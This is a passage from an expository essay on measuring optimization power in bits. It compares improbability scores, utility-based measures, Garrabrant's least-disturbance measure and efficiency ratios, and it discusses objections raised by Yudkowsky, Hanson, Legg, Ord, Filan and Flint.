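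This doesn't depend on the unit or the zero point, but it doesn't do what they wanted. The worst outcome adds nothing to the total, so when there are three outcomes, the best and second best together make up all of it, and the second best scores 0 bits however good it is. In the example, the sure 9 scores 0 bits and the even gamble averages 4.4 bits.

The weighted score also depends on outcomes that never happen. Suppose someone adds an outcome with a utility of minus one million and a probability of zero. It becomes the new worst outcome, from which the formula measures all the others. From that far away, 0, 9 and 10 are practically equal, so the weights stop making a difference and the weighted score matches the ordinary one. The score for the sure 9 rises from 0 bits to 1. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but that doesn't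 follow from their formula. They are still right that the measure is too brittle to use, since an impossible outcome can cancel the weighting.

### Utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, 2021) connects utility with bits in another way. An efficient code gives short descriptions to outcomes that are likely under a probabilistic model, as Morse code gives a single dot to the common letter E. If we choose a model that makes desirable outcomes likely, we can treat optimization as reducing the number of bits needed to describe the world in that model's code. For example, if the model assigns a high probability to a house and a low one to a pile of lumber, a builder who turns the lumber into a house reduces the number of bits.

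For any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes, such a model gives outcome x the probability 2^u(x) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An efficient code then describes x in

log₂ Z − u(x) bits

so each extra unit of utility saves one bit. Outcomes with utilities 0, 9 and 10 take 10.6, 1.6 and 0.6 bits. Compared with random sampling, the sure 9 saves 4.5 bits on average and the even gamble saves 0.5, which puts them in the right order.

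But the number of bits depends on the unit of utility. If we write the same preferences as 0, 90 and 100, the sure 9, now written as 90, saves 45 bits. Wentworth notes that every utility function corresponds to a family of models, one for each choice of unit. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that the translation is no use for measuring optimization in bits, because the extra bits are just the extra units of utility.

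One commenter suggested that the unit could be real for systems that favour better options without always choosing the best. If a system chooses the 10 twice as often as the 9, that could define a difference of one bit. The unit would then depend on how strictly the system chooses, and it would not apply to a system that always takes the best option.

A reader of Wentworth's post imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which someone dislikes a random quarter. Avoiding those states shrinks the space of possibilities by only 0.42 bits, whether they are a nuisance or a catastrophe. Wentworth thought the number should be small because the person's preferences are easy to satisfy. He added that a change in utility is large or small only relative to other changes in the same utility function.

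The reader then supplied such a comparison. Suppose half the states she likes are worth 1 to her and the other half 2. If the disliked states are worth 0, she would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of a disliked state to move from a state worth 1 to one worth 2. If they are worth −100, she would accept a risk of only about 1 per cent. Rescaling the values can't remove this difference in her preferences, but avoiding the disliked states takes 0.42 bits in both cases. Wentworth's point about the ease of satisfying her is sound, but as the reader argued, that ease doesn't show how much is at stake.

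### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

After these failures, *Optimisation Measures* starts from the other end and lists what a measure based on utility should satisfy. It compares the default distribution over outcomes with the distribution that results from an action, and sets seven conditions:

1. *Continuity*: small changes in either distribution or in the utilities don't make the measure jump.
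2. *Invariance under positive scaling*: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. *Invariance under translation*: adding the same amount to all utilities changes nothing.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility*: an action that leaves expected utility at its default level gets zero.
5. *Strict monotonicity*: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher figure.
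6. *Convex-linearity*: choosing between two actions by a coin flip gets the average of their two figures, and likewise for any other odds.
7. *Interesting and not weird*: the measure isn't brittle, and it offers insights that are hard to get from the utility function directly.

According to Proposition 1 in the post, a measure meets the first six conditions only if it is the expected value of a rescaled utility function, with the zero point set so that the default distribution gets zero.

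The proof begins with convex-linearity, which implies that the measure is an average of figures for individual outcomes. The two invariance conditions ensure that these figures depend only on the preferences and the default distribution, whatever scale someone uses for utility. The figures can therefore serve as a utility function themselves. By strict monotonicity, they rank all gambles exactly as the original utilities do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that two utility functions with the same ranking of gambles can differ only in unit and zero point. The fourth condition fixes the zero point, which leaves

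measure = c × (expected utility after the action − default expected utility)

where c is positive and may depend on the default distribution and the preferences, but not on the action.

In the example, the sure 9 gains 4.5 units over random sampling and the even gamble gains 0.5. Every measure that meets the six conditions therefore scores the sure 9 about nine times as high as the gamble. Dividing the gains by the difference between the best and worst utilities gives 0.45 and 0.05, and dividing them by the standard deviation gives 1.0 and 0.11, but the choice of divisor changes only the unit.

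The result needs one exception, for someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. Multiplying another person's utilities by ever smaller numbers brings them arbitrarily close to indifference, where the measure must be zero. But by the second condition, this scaling never changes the measure, so the measure can't be continuous at indifference.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regard the proposition as moderately strong evidence that the seventh condition conflicts with the other six. It falls short of proof because c could depend on the preferences in some subtle and illuminating way. But c cancels out of any comparison between two actions with the same goal and default, so an interesting choice of c could matter only when comparing actions across goals or defaults.

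The improbability score meets both invariance conditions and convex-linearity, but it fails the other three of the first six. Strict monotonicity fails because the even gamble outscores the sure 9. The fourth condition fails because random sampling averages 0.51 bits. Continuity fails because, as the value of the middle outcome rises gradually from 9 to 10, the best outcome's score stays at 9.97 bits until the two tie, then drops to 1 bit.

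### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agency, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five properties. It depends on disturbance, which is how much an action changes the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is the least disturbance that would achieve an expected utility at least as high as the action's. *Optimisation Measures* measures disturbance by relative entropy from the default distribution.

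The even gamble departs from random sampling by about 4.5 bits of relative entropy, but nearly all of this is unnecessary for its gain in expected utility. Moving 5.5 percentage points of probability from 0 to 9 would raise expected utility just as much with a departure of only 0.009 bits, so the gamble scores 0.009 bits. The sure 9 scores about 1 bit, because no distribution much closer to random sampling has as high an expected utility. For small improvements, the score grows with the square of the gain, so raising expected utility by 1 instead of 0.5 takes about 0.036 bits, four times as much.

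These figures measure the relative entropy of the new distribution from the default. The formula in the post reverses the two distributions, which gives the sure 9 about 1.7 bits and a sure 10 infinitely many. The order also affects continuity. With the order used here, the score for a sure 10 drops from 9.97 bits to 1 when the middle outcome reaches the same value, just as the improbability score does, whereas with the post's order it stays infinite.

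Garrabrant's idea covers only improvements, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel add a negative counterpart for actions that lower expected utility. This counterpart measures the least disturbance needed to bring expected utility back to its default level. In the example, a saboteur who guarantees an outcome of 0 gets −0.86 bits, whereas the improbability score would be zero.

To see what the measure loses without convex-linearity, suppose two outcomes are equally likely. An action that guarantees the better one gets 1 bit, and doing nothing gets zero. Someone who flips a coin to decide whether to act gets the better outcome three quarters of the time. Convex-linearity would give her half a bit, but the least disturbance that produces those odds is 0.19 bits.

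Garrabrant's measure therefore can't assign bits to each outcome and then average them. An observer who sees a single car leave a factory can give it an improbability score, but to apply Garrabrant's measure she also needs to know what else the factory might have produced, and how often. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without a notion of the information in a single message.

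| Condition | Improbability score | Utility-weighted score | Gain divided by default utility | Least disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unit of utility doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero point doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict monotonicity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Convex-linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

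The table follows the verdicts in *Optimisation Measures*.

### Altair's defence of orderings

By 2023 Altair had come to think that optimization has nothing to do with utility functions. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he defined it as movement up an ordering and added that only agents need utilities, because they choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose the states A to E run from worst to best. The ordering alone doesn't determine whether a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D is better than a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. To choose, an agent needs to know how much better E is than D. Natural selection involves no such choice, since mutations occur at random and some of the organisms die.

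MacDermott answered that weights might make sense even for a mindless process. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could define something like a utility function. He conceded that measuring the ball's success against weights taken from its own behaviour would be somewhat circular. Altair replied that he works with deterministic systems, which follow a single path, so there are no such frequencies to consider.

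Altair's position is consistent for a single finished outcome, because the score then requires only a ranking. It doesn't justify averaging scores over uncertain outcomes. His own example shows that an ordering isn't enough to choose between gambles, since the sure 9 is more likely to reach 9 but only the gamble can reach 10. Averaging the scores still ranks the two options, because it treats the scores as utilities, replacing the values 0, 9 and 10 with 0, 1 and 9.97.

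In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky had suggested another way to deal with uncertainty. If the utility function is known, one can rank plans by expected utility and measure how improbable it is that a random plan would do at least as well. Suppose one plan in 100 has an expected utility of at least 9, and two in five have at least 5. The sure 9 scores 6.6 bits, and the even gamble, with an expected utility of 5, scores 1.3. This ranks them correctly whatever the unit of utility, but it requires a reference distribution over plans. Armstrong's objection also applies, because a plan only slightly better than another may be thousands of bits rarer.

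A commenter under *Optimisation Measures* questioned whether a measure of optimization should depend on how desirable the outcome is. In the commenter's example, someone who wants to maximize her income can take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The commenter saw no reason to assume that the robbery takes less optimization power. The respondent agreed that optimization power could reasonably mean how difficult a state is to achieve, but had the opposing intuition that only useful optimization deserves credit. On that view, a successful robbery that brings in little money and no enjoyment may not be impressive, however hard it was.

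The improbability score doesn't credit the robbery either. If outcomes are ranked by income, the target for the robbery includes the menial job and every other outcome that pays at least as much, so the robbery can't score higher than the job. A robber who evades the police with great skill gets the same score as anyone else who ends the day with the same amount of money.

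## Improbability, difficulty and the ability of the optimizer

The score depends only on the outcome, not on the robber's skill. Inferring ability from a high score is therefore risky, because it assumes that improbable outcomes are hard to reach, and some are trivial to reach.

### Improbable but easy

In the comments under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares two tasks that each require 10 million bits of output. In one, no two neighbouring bits may differ. In the other, the bits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Only two strings meet the first requirement, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can achieve it.

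Making the song is much harder, but it scores lower because more strings qualify. Ord guessed that millions of times as many do, which would lower the score by only about 20 bits. The real difference is probably much larger, since songs can vary in so many ways. If 2^1,000,000 files of this length sound nice, a song scores 9 million bits.

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* gives an example of an easy task and a hard task with equal scores. In both, someone knows x and z and has to find y. In the easy task, x + y must equal z, so the answer is z − x. In the hard task, x is a logical formula, y assigns true or false to each of its variables, and the formula must have the truth value z. Suppose the numbers have 1,000 binary digits, and the formula has 1,000 variables and only one assignment that works. Each task then has one solution among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and scores 1,000 bits.

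Any calculator can subtract, but finding the assignment is the *Boolean satisfiability problem*, which no known method solves quickly for every formula. The commenter doubts the usefulness of a definition that gives a calculator program the same rank as a machine that can solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

Another commenter compared landscapes and concluded that an optimizer's power should be an average over a class of them. On a map of a million squares, reaching the highest one scores 19.9 bits, whether the map shows one hill or a mountain range. A climber that always steps uphill reaches the top of a single hill from anywhere, but in a range it stops at the first peak it reaches. If 1 per cent of the map is at least as high as that peak, the climber scores 6.6 bits. If half the maps in the class show one hill and half show a range, this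 climber averages 13.3 bits, while a searcher that always finds the highest square averages 19.9.

Shane Legg, who had worked with Hutter on defining machine intelligence, stated the objection in general terms in 2008. He argued that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if a smooth slope leads to it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or its structure is misleading. He added that a very simple program on modest hardware can get an enormous score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

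One reader suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones so that target sizes would be comparable. Legg replied that this is always possible, since one could list all the candidates from best to worst and pick the first. But making that list requires solving the problem, so searching the converted space no longer tests the optimizer.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied to Ord that the string of identical bits seems easy because a person immediately sees a short program for it and doesn't notice the work of inventing that program. A different mind might struggle with the string and find songs easy. If the searcher could only submit random strings to a black box that accepts or rejects them, the string of identical bits would be harder to find than the song.

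This is true for a box that only answers yes or no. Another reader pointed out that the string becomes much easier than the song again if the box gives grades, such as the number of neighbouring pairs that match. Flipping every bit after a certain point changes only one pair, so the searcher can try this at each of the 9,999,999 pairs and keep the flips that raise the grade. That takes about 10 million tests, compared with an average of 2^9,999,999 for random guessing. Grades for songs would help less, because flipping part of a music file rarely makes the song slightly nicer.

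Yudkowsky also distinguished between the effort a problem seems to require, the optimization power exerted in solving it, and the intelligence used. He gave the example of a program that provably plays perfect checkers from the opening position. He regards the program as the most powerful possible optimizer for that game, though not the most efficient. He holds this view even though some might say that checkers no longer requires optimization, since the program's moves follow as mechanically as water runs downhill.

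The distinction is consistent, but it concedes that the score need not measure ability. If effort and intelligence are separate quantities, a score of 9,999,999 bits need not reflect much of either. The score measures how hard a task is for someone who draws at random. Most searchers exploit the structure of the task, which the score doesn't measure, just as functional information doesn't measure how easily a function evolves.

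Yudkowsky takes structure into account by asking how hard it is to find an algorithm that searches the space well. He doubts that a space has any inherent easiness other than how easy it is for random selection. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves in small steps, while a human engineer uses the slope's steepness and curvature to leap ahead, and neither of them defines how easy the slope is.

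One alternative is to sample programs instead of outcomes, as the universal prior does. If a 200-bit program prints the string of identical bits, the string scores at most 200 bits under that prior, which seems about right for such a simple string. But a program that solves satisfiability by trying every assignment is also short, even though it takes far too long to run.

### Exhaustive search

A searcher that tries every candidate always finds the best one, so it always gets the highest score the outcome space allows. A commenter observed in 2008 that exhaustive search is usually the "best" algorithm on any measure that leaves out the number of tries, the time and the cost. Yampolskiy (2011) finds it amazing that brute force, the simplest algorithm to discover and implement, also gives exact solutions to the hardest computational problems. But it is so inefficient that people usually consider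 it inapplicable to difficult problems of any real size.

Suppose a lock has 100 switches and only one setting opens it, so opening it scores 100 bits. A machine that tests a billion settings a second will certainly open it, but may need 40 trillion years.

In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the score replied that it already accounts for resources such as time, because it is based on the outcome that a system actually achieves. If someone will smash the machine after a year, it has time to test about 2⁵⁵ settings, so its chance of opening the lock is about 2⁻⁴⁵ and its expected score is practically zero.

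The critic largely conceded this point but said that someone still has to specify the limits. Otherwise the measure is undefined, because the score for exhaustive search depends on how long it runs. At a billion tests a second, the search is certain to hit a target of about 39 bits in ten minutes and about 58 bits in ten years. The defender answered that a score belongs to a particular system, including its code, its hardware and the power available to it, and that only an algorithm considered apart from any machine lacks a definite score. The critic had also complained that the score covers one problem at a time, whereas "power" suggests a more general capability.

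Scoring the whole system is the right approach for predicting what it will do. It is less helpful for judging how well the system works, because a crude program on a supercomputer can outscore a clever one on a laptop. It also requires deciding where the system ends. A reader imagined two identical computers buried on the Moon, one of which has enough energy nearby to dig itself out. That computer is more powerful if the energy counts as part of the system, but if the energy counts as part of the surroundings, two equally powerful computers will have very different effects on the future.

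### What to divide by

Yudkowsky treated power and intelligence as separate quantities. When a reader objected that a man would become less intelligent if someone amputated his limbs, Yudkowsky replied that the man would become less powerful, and that if he could still shape the world as he wished, he must be very intelligent. Yudkowsky regarded intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, so he proposed measuring it by dividing optimization power by the resources used. He wanted a measure on which natural selection, which runs millions of actual experiments, scores lower than human engineers.

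Hanson objected that simply dividing bits of optimization by resources makes little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky agreed that the method was naive. He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably better designed.

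A comparison with random sampling supports him. If each random draw took only one operation, best-of-n sampling would average 40.7 bits for a trillion operations and 41.7 for two trillion. The first mind does slightly worse than this, while the second beats it by 38 bits. A real search needs more than one operation per draw, so the first mind may be better than this comparison suggests, but the ratio does not show the difference between the two minds at all.

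Dividing bits by the resources used also favors doing very little. A single random draw averages 1.44 bits, while the best of a million averages 20.76, or about 0.00002 bits per draw, so stopping after one draw gives the highest ratio. A commenter similarly pointed out that bacteria might score as smarter than humans, because they use far fewer resources even though they accomplish far less. Subtracting the logarithm of the number of draws works better, because doubling the draws then adds almost nothing to the score by itself.

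It remains unclear which resources to count when measuring an optimizer's efficiency. Suppose two programs each find a 60-bit design, one in an hour using 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity and the other in ten hours using 1. The first finds ten times as many bits per hour, and the second ten times as many per kilowatt-hour. Combining time and energy into one unit requires a price for each. Yudkowsky considers market prices but says they only leave the problem of valuation to the hedge funds that set them. Prices also cannot help measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because a more intelligent economy might value the same resources differently.

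Some inputs do not come in units. Yudkowsky gives the example of an essay that draws on a thousand separate memories. The memories aren't interchangeable, writing the essay doesn't use them up, and two copies of the finished essay are worth about as much as one.

Hanson suggested a *production function*, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. It would show how much an additional hour or processor improves the result. Yudkowsky replied that this also divides output by resources, only at the margin. He still wanted a way to compare systems with different goals without assuming what their resources are worth.

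Yudkowsky concedes that he may have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks one system above another only if it does better with the same resources. He argues that human engineers, given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, would produce far better designs than biology has. This ranking needs no common unit, but it requires knowing what each system would do with the other's resources. A commenter raised this problem about the minds with 40 and 80 bits. Nobody has said how the 40-bit mind would perform with two trillion operations, and some minds might be unable to use extra memory, or might stop working with half of what they have.

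Even a perfect measure of efficiency might not match what people mean by intelligence. A commenter compared a program that runs on a supercomputer and thinks at the level of a third-grader with one that runs on a phone, uses a thousandth of the resources, and thinks at the level of a second-grader. Most people would call the first more intelligent.

### Goals that are too easy

A very capable optimizer can also get a low score. A commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a sphere around a star to power a search of the universe for evidence that someone tricked it and the coin still exists. The AI scores slightly less than 1 bit, because without its interference the coin would fail to land heads slightly more than half the time, assuming it can land on its edge.

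No optimizer can score more than −log₂ of the probability that random sampling reaches the best outcome, however capable it is. To measure the AI's ability, someone has to give it a harder goal or make this one harder. For example, if a thousand people were trying to force the coin to land heads and would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time without the AI, the AI would score about 10 bits for keeping it from landing heads.

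One could also score the AI's plan. If the AI's goal is to minimize the risk of heads, the score can measure how rarely a random plan leaves so little risk. Suppose one plan in 2⁴⁰ reduces the risk to a billionth or less. A plan that leaves a risk of exactly a billionth scores 40 bits, although the coin's final state is no better than after an ordinary flip that came up tails. The score still wouldn't show that the extra caution was worth a star.

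### Passwords, fortunes and luck

An optimizer can score highly because of something it happens to have. A commenter supposed that the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. Nobody would call him more intelligent than Einstein, but he can now achieve much more. He can do so because he can think of actions that don't occur to Einstein, most of which start with logging in to the account, rather than because of status or strength.

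If the password consists of 12 random keyboard characters, guessing it scores 79 bits. Dividing that score by the resources used would make him look brilliant, since he spends only a few seconds typing. Testing him on a wide range of tasks wouldn't expose him either, because money helps with nearly all of them. The comparison is fair only if Einstein gets the password too, or if nobody may use it. Intelligence tests take the second approach when they fix the time and ban mechanical aids.

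Hanson raised the same problem about wealth and power, which also let people achieve goals that were improbable beforehand. Another commenter called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, since instead of inventing a phone, a person can buy one that skilled engineers designed. On this view, a rich heir's high scores reflect the ability of the people he pays.

The opposite case is a brilliant AI on a computer with no connection to the outside world, which scores nothing because it cannot steer anything. One commenter thought this showed that the definition had left out power. Yudkowsky had asked how anyone would distinguish Deep Blue from a heavy metal box if it had no way to communicate its moves. An observer would have to connect it to something and see what it did, so ability includes what a system would do with suitable means as well as what it has done.

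The effect of luck on the score is harder to remove, because there may be nothing to take away from the optimizer. Suppose a woman buys one lottery ticket at odds of 1 in 14 million and wins the jackpot. Her win scores 23.7 bits, and so would a fraudster's rigged win in the same lottery. The score depends on q, the chance that a random ticket wins, while the winner's ability depends on p, her own chance of winning. A single win is possible whether p is 1 in 14 million or 1, though background knowledge may favour one explanation over the other.

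Repeated trials help to estimate p. The commenter who discussed the machine with eight puzzle states also considered a less reliable solver. In three runs, it reaches the second-best state twice, scoring 2 bits each time, and the best state once, scoring 3 bits, for an average of 2.33 bits. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives an estimated 2/5 chance of reaching the best state and an expected score of 2.4 bits. But if the solver's actual chance is 90 per cent, its expected score is 2.9 bits, and it would reach the best state exactly once in three runs about 3 per cent of the time.

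The commenter gives the example of a person who might exert a trillion bits of optimization in her life but average only a million if history were rerun many times with small changes. The trillion would correctly measure what she did but greatly overestimate her ability.

### How many draws would explain the result

The commenter who proposed the ladder of simpler systems also suggested estimating ability directly. This method assumes that the optimizer works like best-of-n sampling with an unknown n, and uses its results to infer which values of n are plausible.

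Let u again be the share of random draws that rank below a result, so that its density is n × u^(n−1). For k independent results, the value of n that makes them most probable is

n = k / (−ln u₁ − ln u₂ − … − ln u_k)

where n need not be a whole number. For a single result in the top thousandth, u is 0.999 and the estimate is about 1,000. In general, one result of s bits gives an estimate of about 2^s when s is large, so the estimate adds nothing to the score. The advantage of the method is that it also shows how uncertain the estimate is:

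| Number of results | Estimate of n | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 25 to 3,700 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 325 to 2,050 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 610 to 1,480 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 810 to 1,210 |

One result cannot even distinguish an optimizer that picks the best of 30 from one that picks the best of 3,000.

A lucky draw affects the estimate of n less than it affects an average of scores. Suppose someone has 19 results typical of random sampling and one that a random draw would match once in 14 million tries. Her average score is about 2.6 bits, nearly the average for the best of three random draws. The estimate of n is still close to 1, because the formula adds up shortfalls, and one exceptional result cannot offset the shortfalls of the other 19.

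For the same reason, occasional failures sharply lower the estimate of n. If 19 results are at the top thousandth and one is average, n falls from 1,000 to about 28, although the average score is still 9.5 bits. The best of 1,000 draws would practically never be average, so a single average result is strong evidence against such a high n. The model is therefore a poor fit for an optimizer whose performance occasionally drops, such as a skilled surgeon who sometimes falls ill.

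The commenter considers another model, in which the system favours options in proportion to an exponential function of their value, and the strength of that preference measures its power. The model fails if very large values are too common under random sampling. Replacing each option's value with its rank avoids the problem and gives nearly the same results as a large n. The commenter thinks any such measure should be judged by whether it helps people reach true conclusions when they argue about possible optimizers, and worries that most people will find the range of plausible values hard to calculate and communicate.

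Estimating n accounts for luck but not for difficulty. A few lines of code that print ten million identical bits get an n of about 2^9,999,999, and the man with the password also gets a very high n.

### Scores averaged over many tasks

Yudkowsky requires intelligence to work across domains. He gives the example of a bee, which builds hives, and a beaver, which builds dams. Neither can do the other's work, but a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Averaging over many tasks seems a natural way to measure this general ability, though the average depends on which tasks are chosen, and a theorem shows that it is useless if all tasks are included with equal weight.

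David Wolpert and William Macready published the *no-free-lunch theorem* for optimization in 1997. It concerns searchers that test candidates from a finite set one at a time and never test the same one twice. Each candidate has one of a finite number of possible values. They showed that if every way of assigning values to candidates is equally likely, all such searchers have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of values in the same number of tests.

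Suppose three designs have the values 1, 2 and 3, in an unknown order. One searcher always tests A and B. Another tests A first, then tests B if A is worth 1 and C otherwise. Of the six possible orders, each searcher finds the best design in four and the second best in two, so both average 1.25 bits. The second searcher's rule doesn't help because, whatever A is worth, B and C are equally likely to be the better of the two.

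If there are many candidates and no ties, every search of m tests scores almost the same number of bits, averaged over all objectives, as the best of m random draws. For a thousand tests, the average is about 10.8 bits whether the searcher climbs uphill, climbs downhill or picks candidates in alphabetical order. The average can therefore show how many tests a searcher made, but not whether it chose them well.

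The theorem also explains why Legg told Yudkowsky that only a strong believer in no free lunch could deny his objection. If all objectives are equally likely, no slope reliably leads to the target, so a measure based only on the target's size would capture difficulty correctly. Such a measure fails to do so for real tasks because they have structure that an optimizer can exploit.

Ord asked Yudkowsky which problem domains he wanted to include, assuming that the theorem ruled out including all of them. Yudkowsky had already written that no intelligence can optimize in every possible universe, since most of them are completely disordered. He describes the human domain as "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes". Turning this description into a measure requires weighting the tasks, which again raises the problem of the reference distribution. Legg and Hutter give more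 weight to simpler environments, which avoids the theorem but makes their results depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

A fixed set of tasks also tends to exclude shortcuts. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky says that plucking the opponent's queen off the board breaks the rules of chess, but that a similar move in real life would count as creative, and he wants a definition that treats it that way. He admits that this makes a practical test hard to devise, because its designers cannot list every shortcut in advance.

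One commenter suggested instead putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which one is left at the end, or whose goal the state of the room satisfies. This test rewards creative shortcuts and needs no list of tasks. It works only if a large difference in rank almost always predicts the winner, but A could beat B and B beat C while C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. The commenter was also unsure whether the idea helps with an optimizer that has no opponents.

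### Bottle caps and planets

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan argues that an object can score well without optimizing at all. He objects to definitions that count a system as optimizing for a goal if the goal does better than it would if the system did not exist or if someone scrambled its parts at random. A bottle cap is only a piece of plastic, but it meets both versions of the definition. Without the cap, water would probably spill from the bottle, and a random arrangement of the same plastic would almost never seal it. Filan credits Demski with at least half of the example.

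If a bottle without a cap would stay full in a bag one day in 1,024, the cap scores 10 bits a day. The score fairly measures the cap's effect, and the cap's shape is good evidence that somebody designed it. But we can't tell from the score that the designer, not the cap, is able to solve problems. In a later review of his post, Filan says agency is a fact about how a system works inside. If he is right, no measure based only on outcomes can detect it.

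*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the reverse failure. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described cases in which someone acts by her own choice but could not have acted otherwise, because somebody else would have made her do it. Filan realized that some optimizers fail the definition in similar cases. For example, a chess program finds a winning move while a second program stands ready to play the same move if the first doesn't. The move would be played even without the first program, so the first program scores zero compared with the world without it, although it found the move itself.

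Laws of physics can score even higher than bottle caps. According to the *principle of least action*, the path of a system such as a group of planets makes a quantity called the action as small as possible, or at least stationary, compared with slightly different paths between the same two endpoints. A commenter asked Yudkowsky whether this made the principle infinitely intelligent. The paths surprised the commenter as Kasparov's moves did, because each had a smaller action than any path the commenter could have proposed. If we rank paths by their action, a path drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of matching the best one, so the score is infinite.

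Yudkowsky requires that there be no better description that avoids mentioning optimization. This case fails that requirement because Newton's laws predict the same path moment by moment, without reference to a goal. The planets also aren't steering towards a fixed endpoint. If a passing star pushed a planet aside, the planet would follow a new path of stationary action to a different place.

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the *basin*, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. He does not separate the engine that does the optimizing from the thing it optimizes, and considers only whether the whole system tends towards the target.

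The test handles many of the difficult cases well. If a jolt knocks the cap off, it doesn't screw itself back on. The lottery winner would probably lose if someone stirred the balls for another second. But a robot that tidies a room will start again if a child empties a box of toys on the floor. A disturbance works like a new trial with a different starting point, so it helps separate ability from luck. The test also fits Yudkowsky's own description of an optimizer as something that squeezes the future into a region across a range of starting conditions.

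One reader also used the definition to describe ability. An object solves a task if adding it to the environment creates an optimizing system for that task. The object's performance depends on how fast the system reaches the target and how much disturbance the system withstands, and its generality on the number and variety of tasks it can solve.

But the test sets no threshold for how small the target must be. A reader asked whether a system would still be optimizing if its target contained only one state fewer than the whole space, and suggested using the ratio of the two sizes as a measure of power. If the larger set is the basin, the logarithm of that ratio is the improbability score of a state that barely reaches the target, so it again depends on how the states are weighted.

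The marble in a round bowl passes the test because it rolls back after every nudge. With positions weighted equally, its ratio gives 13.3 bits. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization". Most definitions include them, although people usually care about optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive.

The range of disturbances also needs a limit. An ordinary bottle cap withstands some shaking, but a commenter imagined a superintelligent cap with its own manufacturing arms, which humans could not remove. The commenter concluded that a real optimizer succeeds in a much larger set of circumstances, including hostile ones. This makes optimization a matter of degree, and anyone measuring it has to decide which circumstances count and how much.

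The test also doesn't show which part of a system is responsible for the result. A program passes easily if it restores its ten million identical bits whenever someone flips a few of them. So does a foolish rich man whose lawyers recover his money every time someone steals it. Flint's definition treats the man, the lawyers and the money as one system, so finding out whether the man or his lawyers are clever requires testing them separately.
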